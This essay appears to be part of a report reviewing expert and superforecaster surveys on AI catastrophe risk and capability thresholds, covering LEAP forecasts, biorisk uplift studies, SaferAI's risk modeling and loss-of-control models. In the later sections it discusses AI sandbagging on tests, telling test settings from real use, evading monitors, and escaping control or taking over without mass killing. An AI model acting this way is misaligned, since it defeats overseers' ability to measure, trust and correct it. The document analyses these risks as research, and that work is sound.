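In the adversarial collaboration, opponents proposed cruxes to each other. The same institute also interviewed people one at a time. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. The interviewers asked each person for events that would make human extinction from AI more or less likely, usually at three dates before 2100. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, possibly given that an earlier event in the chain had happened. The result is a tree that branches at each event and shows how much the event would change the probability of extinction from AI.

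The researchers turned the interviews into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters answered them, and the researchers compared a selection with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Based on the superforecasters' probabilities, the questions about 2030 from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The individual scores are more useful for thinking about thresholds. The top question, which scored 6.3% of the maximum, was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The next, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Whether developers would have to try to disable an expensive AI after it sought power scored 1.6%. A well-known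 bet on whether a machine will pass a version of the Turing test scored 0.27%, and a question about machines matching human intelligence scored 0.14%.

These superforecasters, like the skeptics of 2023, would learn far more from seeing AI do harm than from seeing it match people on a test. But an event in which AI kills many people and nobody responds well would come too late to prevent those deaths. It would also be poor evidence about a capability threshold, because it depends on motive and a failure of government as well as ability.

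The experts were more interested than the superforecasters in advanced capabilities and in whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak. Most of the experts in their sample were worried while most of the superforecasters weren't, so the difference could come from either profession or opinion. Many of the forecasts were also snap judgments of a minute or less. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, along with the question about extinction, which could eventually show whether a larger crowd ranks them the same way.

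### Takeovers that people survive

Both studies define catastrophe mainly by how few people are left. For the conditional trees, AI had to reduce the world's population below 5,000. The adversarial collaboration used a slightly broader definition, but one reader objected that it still covered only about a quarter of the catastrophic AI takeovers they expected. AIs that had seized power would probably run a booming economy, and they might spare many people out of mild kindness or because killing them served no purpose. In one of the reader's examples, misaligned AIs gain control of an AI company, ally themselves with a powerful country and slowly gather influence without needing to kill many people. The study would not count this as a catastrophe, even though humanity would have permanently lost control of its future.

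The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but found no satisfactory way to judge whether humanity had lost its long-term potential. Their advisers from the concerned side had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The researchers had also checked a less extreme outcome, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the skeptics, so the gap remained large. Their limited data also suggested that using this outcome would not change the ranking of the cruxes much. They agreed that a better definition should depend on whether AI controls resources and power, and asked for proposals.

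Their check shows that the disagreement isn't just about whether a few people in remote towns would survive, but it doesn't address the objection about takeovers with little or no killing. That objection matters for thresholds because an AI probably needs less capability to take control of the world than to find and kill everyone in it. The skeptics' point about Iqaluit is a good argument against extinction, but it doesn't apply to a takeover, so we can't infer from the skeptics' answers how capable they think an AI would have to be to take control.

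The most worried participant in the study lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% because they had come to think it more likely that AI would take over without causing extinction, an outcome they gave a 10% chance. The definition did not count that outcome, so the lower estimate does not mean they had become more optimistic.

The researchers also said that a question about AI with something like superintelligent capabilities was among those they most wished they had asked. The answers would have shown how much of the 405-year gap between the two groups' dates for displacement comes from disagreement about when to expect such AI, and how much from disagreement about what it could do.

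## Catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The cruxes of 2023 were mostly single findings, such as whether an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a much larger panel how likely a global catastrophe is if AI's overall abilities progress slowly until 2030, and how likely it is if they progress rapidly. Because the same panel answered both questions, the results give two rough points on one curve of risk against capability.

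### The panel and its three versions of 2030

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has answered surveys roughly once a month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe looking for the kind of people policymakers would consult about AI. About a third of the 339 experts work in policy, and the rest are computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. Each of the four fields counts for a quarter of the expert results. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public take the same surveys.

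Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three, answering five or six questions and giving written reasons. That is about eight minutes per question, whereas the median skeptic in the adversarial collaboration spent 80 hours on a single subject. Murphy and colleagues recruited the experts for their standing in their fields, not for any special knowledge of catastrophic risk.

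The first survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030, and later surveys have reused them:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Runs laboratory work with human assistants and quickly improves things like solar cells | Cuts years of research to months or even days and invents things like bespoke cancer cures |
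| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take an experienced person a day | Does almost all of those that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform it |
| Office work | Handles well-defined assistant's tasks of up to an hour | Manages projects lasting several days, including suppliers and budgets | Runs a publishing company or film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
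| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Driving | Can't yet drive everywhere a person can | Drives anywhere a person can | Also drives off-road, and is 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do it in any American home as fast as most people | Do it in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

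The scenarios describe what AI is able to do, whether or not regulators allow it or companies use it. An ability counts only if some AI system has it, costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary and, in most cases, is at least as reliable as that professional. AI might match different columns in different rows, for example if robots lag behind software, so panelists had to pick the scenario that fitted best overall.

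The scenario descriptions contain a lot of detail about dishwashers but nothing about hacking, deception, military strategy or self-replication, which are more relevant to takeover. An AI that outperforms every freelance programmer would presumably be an excellent hacker, and the AI in the rapid scenario would probably meet Carlsmith's definition of an APS system, but each panelist had to infer this alone in a few minutes.

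### The forecasts

LEAP's ninth survey, known as Wave 9, ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. It defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of everyone who was alive when those five years began. That would currently mean more than 800 million deaths. Panelists estimated the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause, and of one that AI directly causes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for AI:

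| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Rapid divided by slow | 12.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rapid minus slow, in percentage points | 0.92 | 4 | 8 |

When no scenario was specified, the experts put the risk at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

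The survey also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert considered a global catastrophe about 30 times less likely than this smaller event. The superforecasters who went through Carlsmith's argument had similar doubts about whether a costly failure would lead to humans losing power.

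In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before things got that bad.

Panelists also disagreed about how much of the total catastrophic risk comes from AI. Some thought AI was becoming so entangled with everything else that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it, while others thought the main non-AI risks were largely separate from it. The median expert attributes about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

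These shares suggest that the experts don't expect powerful AI to reduce other dangers much. Under rapid progress, the median risk from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and subtracting AI's 10% leaves 5% for everything else. Under slow progress, if AI's 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%, which again leaves about 5%. These estimates are rough because medians needn't add up.

### Reading the ratios

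According to the institute's summary, rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely, which is right for 2050 and 2100. The 12-fold ratio for 2030 is less reliable because the median for slow progress is so small. If that median had been 0.2% instead of 0.08%, the ratio would also have been five. Experiments with percentages and odds have shown that the format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of tiny probabilities.

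Catastrophe still appears more sensitive to AI progress than some lesser harms. For example, the median expert expected Americans to report $46 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 if progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, which is only about 50% more.

The scenarios specify AI capabilities only for the end of 2030. By 2045, the world could have built everything in the rapid column even after a slow start, and after a fast start it could have something far more powerful. The figures for 2050 and 2100 therefore compare two paths of AI progress, each of which may include many levels of capability, and don't separate the risk from weak AI from the risk from strong AI.

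The figures for 2030 avoid this problem but have a different one. The rapid scenario describes AI capabilities at the end of that year, when the most capable systems might be only a few months old. The 1% would then mostly reflect dangers that arose before AI reached that level. None of the six figures estimates the risk of living for, say, ten years with AI at the rapid level and nothing stronger, which is the estimate needed to set a threshold.

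Panelists don't seem to expect a world with slow AI progress to become about as dangerous as one with rapid progress by late in the century. The median risk forecast is five percentage points higher for 2100 than for 2050 under rapid progress, but only one point higher under slow progress. Panelists may see a slow start as a sign that AI will stay weaker for a long time, or they may think that a society with more time to prepare could live safely with equally capable AI. The forecasts are compatible with either explanation.

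### What they say about a threshold

Suppose a society refuses to accept more than a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. It would accept the slow scenario, at 1%, but not the rapid scenario, at 5%. Ignoring the complications about timing, the capability threshold is therefore somewhere between an AI that can do half of all day-long programming jobs and one that no freelance programmer can beat. This range is very wide and includes the whole moderate scenario. If the society's limit were 0.5%, even the slow scenario would be past the threshold. Neither scenario would reach it if the limit were 10%.

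The line might also depend on what society gets in return for the risk. LEAP's next survey applied the same scenarios to the benefits of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Some people would accept a higher risk for ten more years of life, but others would not, presumably including many who don't expect to live to 2100.

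The catastrophe could come from misuse or an accident as well as from misalignment, so even an exact threshold on this scale wouldn't be a threshold for misalignment. For the smaller harm event, panelists most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. These categories don't distinguish a cyberattack by a criminal gang from one by an AI acting against its developer's wishes. The definition also leaves out any AI takeover that kills 10% of people or fewer, so a nearly bloodless takeover wouldn't count, and it wouldn't have counted in the adversarial collaboration either.

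In their written reasons, panelists also say that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, which is a concern about speed rather than capability level. Someone could believe that AI at the rapid level would be very dangerous in 2030 but fairly safe in 2070, after 40 years of work on controlling it. For that person, the threshold depends on how long people have had to prepare. To separate speed from level, a survey would have to ask about the same AI arriving at two different dates, and about the same number of years after each arrival.

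The chance of catastrophe given rapid progress can also differ from the chance if someone caused progress to be rapid. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander illustrates conditional forecasting by asking how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already in trouble, a crash would be more likely given a Democratic victory, even if the victory did nothing to cause it.

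Rapid AI progress may carry similar information. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If AI reaches the rapid level by then, governments may well have done little to slow it down, and such governments might also handle an emergency badly. Part of the extra risk would then come from weak government, so a company that sped up its research wouldn't add that part. Rapid progress could also be reassuring, since it may have happened because AI turned out to be easy to control. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress, which seems about right.

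One of the few mentions of a threshold in Wave 9 came in the answers about government restrictions. Some panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI was already dangerously capable. They were talking about a threshold for government action, which can be much lower than the threshold for a disaster that kills 800 million people.

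### The dispute over vote shares

Calculating an overall risk from the two conditional forecasts also requires the probability of each scenario. The LEAP survey asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. In 2025, the first version of Murphy and colleagues' paper nevertheless reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

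Critics pointed out that a share of votes differs from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress might likewise have answered 20% for "rapid" because some colleagues were bound to disagree.

An invented example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Eva thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect on average is:

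0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15% = 22.5%

Her answer would be very close to the reported 23%, although she thinks the probability of rapid progress is less than half that. The average is also the best answer under LEAP's scoring rule for single-number estimates, which penalises the squared error. If the rule penalised the absolute error instead, her best answer would be 15%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

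Probably few panelists did this calculation. Several pages of scenarios followed the question, and a reader could easily have forgotten its wording by the end. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. The 23% is probably a mixture of predicted vote shares and ordinary probabilities, and nobody can now separate them.

Members of the research team defended the design, saying that a panel vote would let them score the question in 2030 even if people still disagreed about which scenario came true. They also thought it useful to have panelists predict the group's verdict, since someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still forecast what everyone else will say. One member argued that the criticism did not greatly affect the paper's results, because several pieces of evidence supported each main finding. But they accepted that the wording was wrong and changed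 it to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The researchers had a good reason to ask about vote shares, but that didn't justify leaving out the simpler question of probability. They could have asked each panelist for both and scored only the vote share.

Another complaint was that even the slow scenario assumes a good deal of progress. Someone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had no option that matched their view, and might have taken the slow scenario as the least progress one could reasonably expect. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers anything slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. That reply addresses the missing option, but not the worry that the slow scenario anchored people's expectations. It also means that panelists who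 imagined rapid progress in Wave 9 could have been thinking of anything from the AI in the table to a superintelligence.

### How likely rapid progress is

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, respondents answered the simpler question of how likely each of the three scenarios was. The average economist gave 61.4% to moderate and rapid progress together, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress.

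Each respondent also forecast the economy under each scenario, so Karger and colleagues could work out why the forecasts differed. Most of the disagreement in long-run forecasts was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less was about how soon it would arrive. The same analysis of catastrophe forecasts would show how much experts disagree about the curve and how much about the speed of progress.

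In Wave 8 of LEAP, in April and May 2026, panelists estimated when the rapid scenario would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their dates for a related milestone, AGI. The definition of AGI used there requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at up to five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster gave a 50% chance by 2047.

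The rapid scenario requires more than this in most respects, including skilled robots and a cost no higher than a human salary, so panelists should expect it later than AGI. Multiplying the median expert's figures gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). That is hard to reconcile with a 23% chance of the more demanding scenario by 2030, especially as the panel's expectations for AI's impact rose between the two surveys. We would expect this mismatch if the critics are right and the 23% overstates how likely panelists thought rapid progress was. It isn't proof, though, because 23% is a mean and a world can best match the rapid scenario without meeting all of it.

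The panel's dates may well be too late. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that experts had underestimated how fast AI would advance and that superforecasters had done worse.

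This record is a reason to give the rapid scenario more weight than the panel did. It doesn't show that the 5% risk for that scenario is too low, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about its effects. If we keep the panel's conditional forecasts but become certain of rapid progress, the risk of catastrophe by 2050 rises from 2% to 5%.

### The missing middle

The moderate scenario matters most for locating a threshold between the other two. We can try to estimate its risk from the published medians, since the overall risk should be the weighted average of the risks in the three scenarios. If we treat the disputed vote shares as probabilities, moderate progress has a 49% chance. With m as the risk by 2050 under moderate progress:

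2% = 0.28 × 1% + 0.49 × m + 0.23 × 5%

This gives m ≈ 1.2%, barely above the figure for slow progress. Based on these numbers, the experts see little extra danger in AI that can manage week-long projects, but expect the danger to rise steeply somewhere between that level and AI that rivals the best human minds.

But the result depends heavily on the weights. If rapid progress has only a 10% chance and moderate progress takes up the difference, m rises to 2%. If rapid progress has a 35% chance, m falls slightly below zero, which is impossible. The medians may also come from different people, and the weights are a year older than the risk estimates. The calculation therefore can't show where the curve gets steep, though asking panelists directly about moderate progress could.

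Asking about more capability levels would mean more work for the panel, but researchers could ask AI models about 20 levels instead of two. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI models make the forecasts. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models update their estimates every week and also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that nobody yet knows how well they do on some other kinds, including conditional forecasts.

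## Tying expert estimates to test scores: methods from misuse research and their limits for misalignment

LEAP's panelists judged how dangerous an AI would be from descriptions of how well it could write novels, program and use a dishwasher. A question tied to a test score is more specific. Experts are given a test and a result, and estimate how likely a particular harm is if an AI achieves that result. Anyone can later run the test to see whether an AI has reached the threshold. Researchers have developed such questions furthest in work on misuse, mainly in biology and computer security.

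### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts said they knew both biosecurity and laboratory work. Participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios about what language models could do.

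One scenario used the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Participants supposed that in early 2026 an AI would match the best of five virologist teams on the test. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year, and some of the other scenarios had a similar effect. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The fivefold rise understates the difference the capability makes, because the 0.3% already includes the chance that AI will have it. If an expert gave the test result a 10% chance, their estimate of the risk without it would have to be about 0.17%, so the risk with it would be nine times as high.

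The estimated risk also depended on safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass their restrictions and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders. For a society that accepts a risk of at most 1% a year, this capability would therefore cross the threshold only without those measures.

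Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey.

Taken literally, the median expert's answers meant that the annual risk was now five times higher. But experts who thought the result was at least five years away may have pictured a system with similarly advanced abilities in many other areas. If so, we can't tell from the score alone whether AI was more dangerous than they had realized, or the test was easier and less relevant to real laboratory work than they had thought.

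### Novices in a real laboratory

Some evidence came from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading AI models of the time, including o3, with safety filters switched off.

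Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the results for all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each task, though both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

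The trial tested whether the chatbots of mid-2025 helped untrained people with separate laboratory tasks. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. The trial didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists, and its models are now well over a year old. It also has little bearing on what a misaligned AI could do for itself, since people did the laboratory work in both groups. But it counts against treating the virology test as a threshold for helping novices, because o3 had matched the virologists on that test and was available to participants who mostly failed.

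In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 27% of people with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 16%. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results, their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

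The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the people with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. These three estimates relate risk to what people manage to do with AI, which is closer to the harm than a written test is. If the line is drawn at 1% risk, the capability threshold falls between a 25% and a 50% success rate.

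The two surveys' estimates are hard to reconcile. The earlier panel's median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI met the virology condition. AI had met it by the time Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the new panel's starting estimate was 0.3%. The new survey also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised its estimate. The panels had different members, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, but governments still shouldn't assume that experts will stand by a conditional forecast once the condition comes true. Touzet and colleagues recommend treating experts' probabilities as starting beliefs and updating them as new test results arrive.

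Researchers can also connect a capability to a harm with an explicit model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgment and a simple calculation to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. In this model, the annual risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack.

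### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a more detailed procedure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* demonstrates it on cyberattacks:

1. **Scenario.** Researchers choose a type of attacker, a target and a method. SaferAI's categories allowed 560 combinations, and the team narrowed these to nine.
2. **Risk factors.** They split the scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success at each necessary stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
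3. **Baseline.** They estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on past incidents, and have a specialist review the figures. In one check, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. **Benchmark indicator.** For each factor, they pick a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test tasks, and rank the tasks by difficulty. The benchmark has to be relevant to the factor and too hard for current models to complete.
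5. **Delphi estimate.** Experts suppose that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can solve. It succeeds at that task more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at harder ones. They estimate the factor for an attacker who has this AI, discuss their answers under the IDEA protocol and estimate again. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty.
6. **Aggregation.** A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, calculates the yearly harm and repeats this many times. Each run uses a single expert's answers, so it never mixes one person's view of the attackers with another's view of the defenses.

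The central calculation is a multiplication:

Expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An example with invented numbers shows how it produces a threshold. The attack has two stages, and both must succeed.

| | No AI | AI solves tasks up to medium difficulty | AI solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 6 | 10 |
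| Chance that stage 1 succeeds | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Chance that stage 2 succeeds if stage 1 does | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| **Expected yearly harm** | **$5 million** | **$10.8 million** | **$120 million** |

If a regulator accepts at most $50 million a year, the threshold lies between the medium and the hardest tasks. Testing a new model shows which side of the threshold it is on.

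None of the factors in the table rises by more than 2.5 times, but together they increase the harm 24-fold. Errors also multiply, so an expert who overestimates each of the five factors by 20% ends up with a total about 2.5 times too high.

SaferAI's procedure also treats some factors as independent when they probably aren't. For example, more criminals would presumably try an attack if it started to succeed more often. And a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the particular danger.

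### Asking for the total directly

One critic of the method thought SaferAI should instead show cybersecurity experts everything known about a new AI model and ask how much damage it would do in a year. The experts could then account for effects that multiplying separate factors leaves out. For example, attacks might become more common once they were profitable, and companies that were losing money would spend more on defense. The critic also didn't think it counted in the method's favor that experts found it easier to agree on narrow questions. If experts agree about every factor but disagree about the total, the critic argued, they must disagree about how the factors combine, and the organizers have hidden that disagreement by choosing the risk model themselves.

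SaferAI's researchers replied that experts had told them narrow questions were easier to reason about, and that a broad question lets each expert picture a different attack. They pointed to studies from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting a quantity into parts had improved estimates, but accepted that those results might not apply here. A total alone also doesn't show which defenses would help most. They would like to try both approaches, but haven't yet had the time, or the money to pay enough experts.

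The critic's objection is serious when the goal is to locate a threshold. The effects that the multiplication leaves out are likely to be largest at high capability levels, where past incidents are also least informative. But asking only for the total would repeat the problem with the MIT panel, whose members gave ratings for very different machines. Experts could instead give both the separate estimates and the total, as the people who went through Carlsmith's six steps did. With five capability levels, this adds only five questions to a long questionnaire. If the two curves cross the regulator's limit at different levels, the experts can discuss why.

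### An attacker with no track record

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* presents the procedure as suitable for loss of control too, but the team has so far tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. SaferAI's researchers have since said they are taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control.

Experts estimating how much AI increases cybercrime can start from a known rate and adjust it, because criminals attacked computers long before language models existed. For loss of control over AI, the rate without AI is zero, so it is meaningless to ask how many times more likely AI makes the outcome. Experts have to estimate its likelihood without a historical figure to adjust.

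The rows for attackers and attempts are harder still. Misuse researchers can study how human attackers have behaved in the past, but in misalignment the attacker is the AI. The number of attempts then depends on the AI's propensity to attack, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure.

Suppose two AI systems get the same score on every capability test. To use invented numbers, each does a billion jobs a year and would succeed in 1% of its attempts to escape human control. The chance of at least one escape in a year is about 1% if the first system makes one attempt per billion jobs, and about 63% if the second makes one per ten million. A curve of risk against test scores would therefore need a separate version for each level of propensity, meaning how often a system attempts to escape. Choosing the right version would require measuring rates as low as one in a billion.

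A capable system might also do badly on a test deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. In the cyberattack example, an AI that solves only the medium tasks has an expected yearly harm of $10.8 million. If there is a 10% chance that it is hiding the ability to solve the hardest tasks, the expected harm roughly doubles to 0.9 × $10.8 million + 0.1 × $120 million, or about $21.7 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that failing to bring out a model's full abilities would make every scenario look safer at once, and says the probability of this failure will probably matter more than any other number in the calculation.

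Sandbagging can distort estimates of misuse too, but a misaligned system could have its own reasons to hide what it can do. To do so, it would first need to recognize that it is being tested. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, an informal literature review by miclchen, cites a finding by Bengio and colleagues that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

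Some researchers are trying to measure dangerous behavior directly. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores each model on behaviors that might precede a loss of control. It then compares the scores with how often the models fail in simulated scenarios, where they pursue misaligned goals and try to evade monitoring. Across 13 models, the correlation was 0.84.

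That is a strong relationship, though with 13 models the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.95. It suggests that a model's behavior in one set of tests helps predict its behavior in another. It is unknown whether either set predicts behavior in real use, and a model that recognized both kinds of test could behave well in both. The correlation also reflects only how models compare with each other, so it doesn't show what score would be dangerous.

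### Models of losing control

Few people have tried to put probabilities on the whole path to loss of control. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), researchers studying catastrophic AI risk usually discuss uncertainty or explore several scenarios without giving explicit probabilities.

A preprint from June 2026 is an exception. It calculates a median 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The calculation covers six threats, one of them malicious misuse. Each has a starting probability, which the model multiplies by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. For AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, the central figures are a 20% starting probability and three safeguards that fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time:

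20% × 60% × 50% × 45% = 2.7%

Adding up all six threats in this way gives about 12.4%, close to the published median.

The inputs came from existing publications, but many are loose readings of them. The 15% starting probability for runaway self-improvement rests partly on Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of APS systems and on an AI Impacts survey, neither of which estimated that threat. The 60% failure rate for keeping an AI contained draws on role-playing games in which one person played the AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The preprint notes that several other figures are inferences not stated in any source.

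The preprint cites its agreement with expert surveys as support, but this support is weak because some of its inputs came from surveys. The narrow interval is also misleading. Each run of the simulation draws every input independently, so high guesses tend to cancel low ones. They wouldn't cancel if the same optimism or pessimism affected every input. The total is about 4% with every input at the bottom of its stated range and about 30% with every input at the top. None of the inputs is a capability level, so even a perfect version of this calculation wouldn't give a capability threshold.

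EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* instead models oversight as a race between people and AI. More advanced AI is better at evading the monitors that catch bad behavior, but it is also better at building them if it cooperates. If people stay ahead, they can correct uncooperative systems and keep using them for oversight, but if they fall behind, they lose that help and may never catch up.

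If this is right, the same AI could be safe in one company and past the threshold in another that had neglected monitoring a year earlier. An expert would need to know the state of the company's oversight as well as the AI's test score. *Engineering a Safer World*, by someone who modeled loss of control at the UK's AI Security Institute, also treats safety as a property of the whole system around an AI.

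*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a safety engineering method that needs no probabilities. It lists how each of the ways people control an AI system could fail, for example because the system deceives the people monitoring it or avoids some of the controls. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a scenario before asking experts for numbers, but it doesn't show how capable the system must be for each failure to occur.

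### Language models on the panel

Because experts are scarce and expensive, *Scalable Delphi* replaces the human panel with language models simulating five experts with different professional backgrounds. Another language model summarizes their answers between rounds.

Since nobody knows the true values of most risk estimates, the researchers first tested the method on results they could check. The simulated experts predicted an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark after seeing other results. Panels run on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, and their predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. On one benchmark, their largest error was on an agent that had outperformed all those they had seen. This is worrying because questions about capability thresholds usually concern an AI more capable than any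 that exists.

The comparison with human experts is harder to interpret, because experts disagree with each other and a simulated panel can match one group of them without being right. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity specialists estimated how likely an attacker was to succeed with AI at five capability levels. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, even though the tasks, scale and wording were the same. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's, while Claude Opus 4.1's were nearly 13 points away from that same panel's.

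The simulated and human panels diverged most on distant extrapolations. When the researchers repeated a study of sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, the two models' medians for 2300 under high warming differed by a factor of 2.6. The simulated experts also seemed overconfident. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

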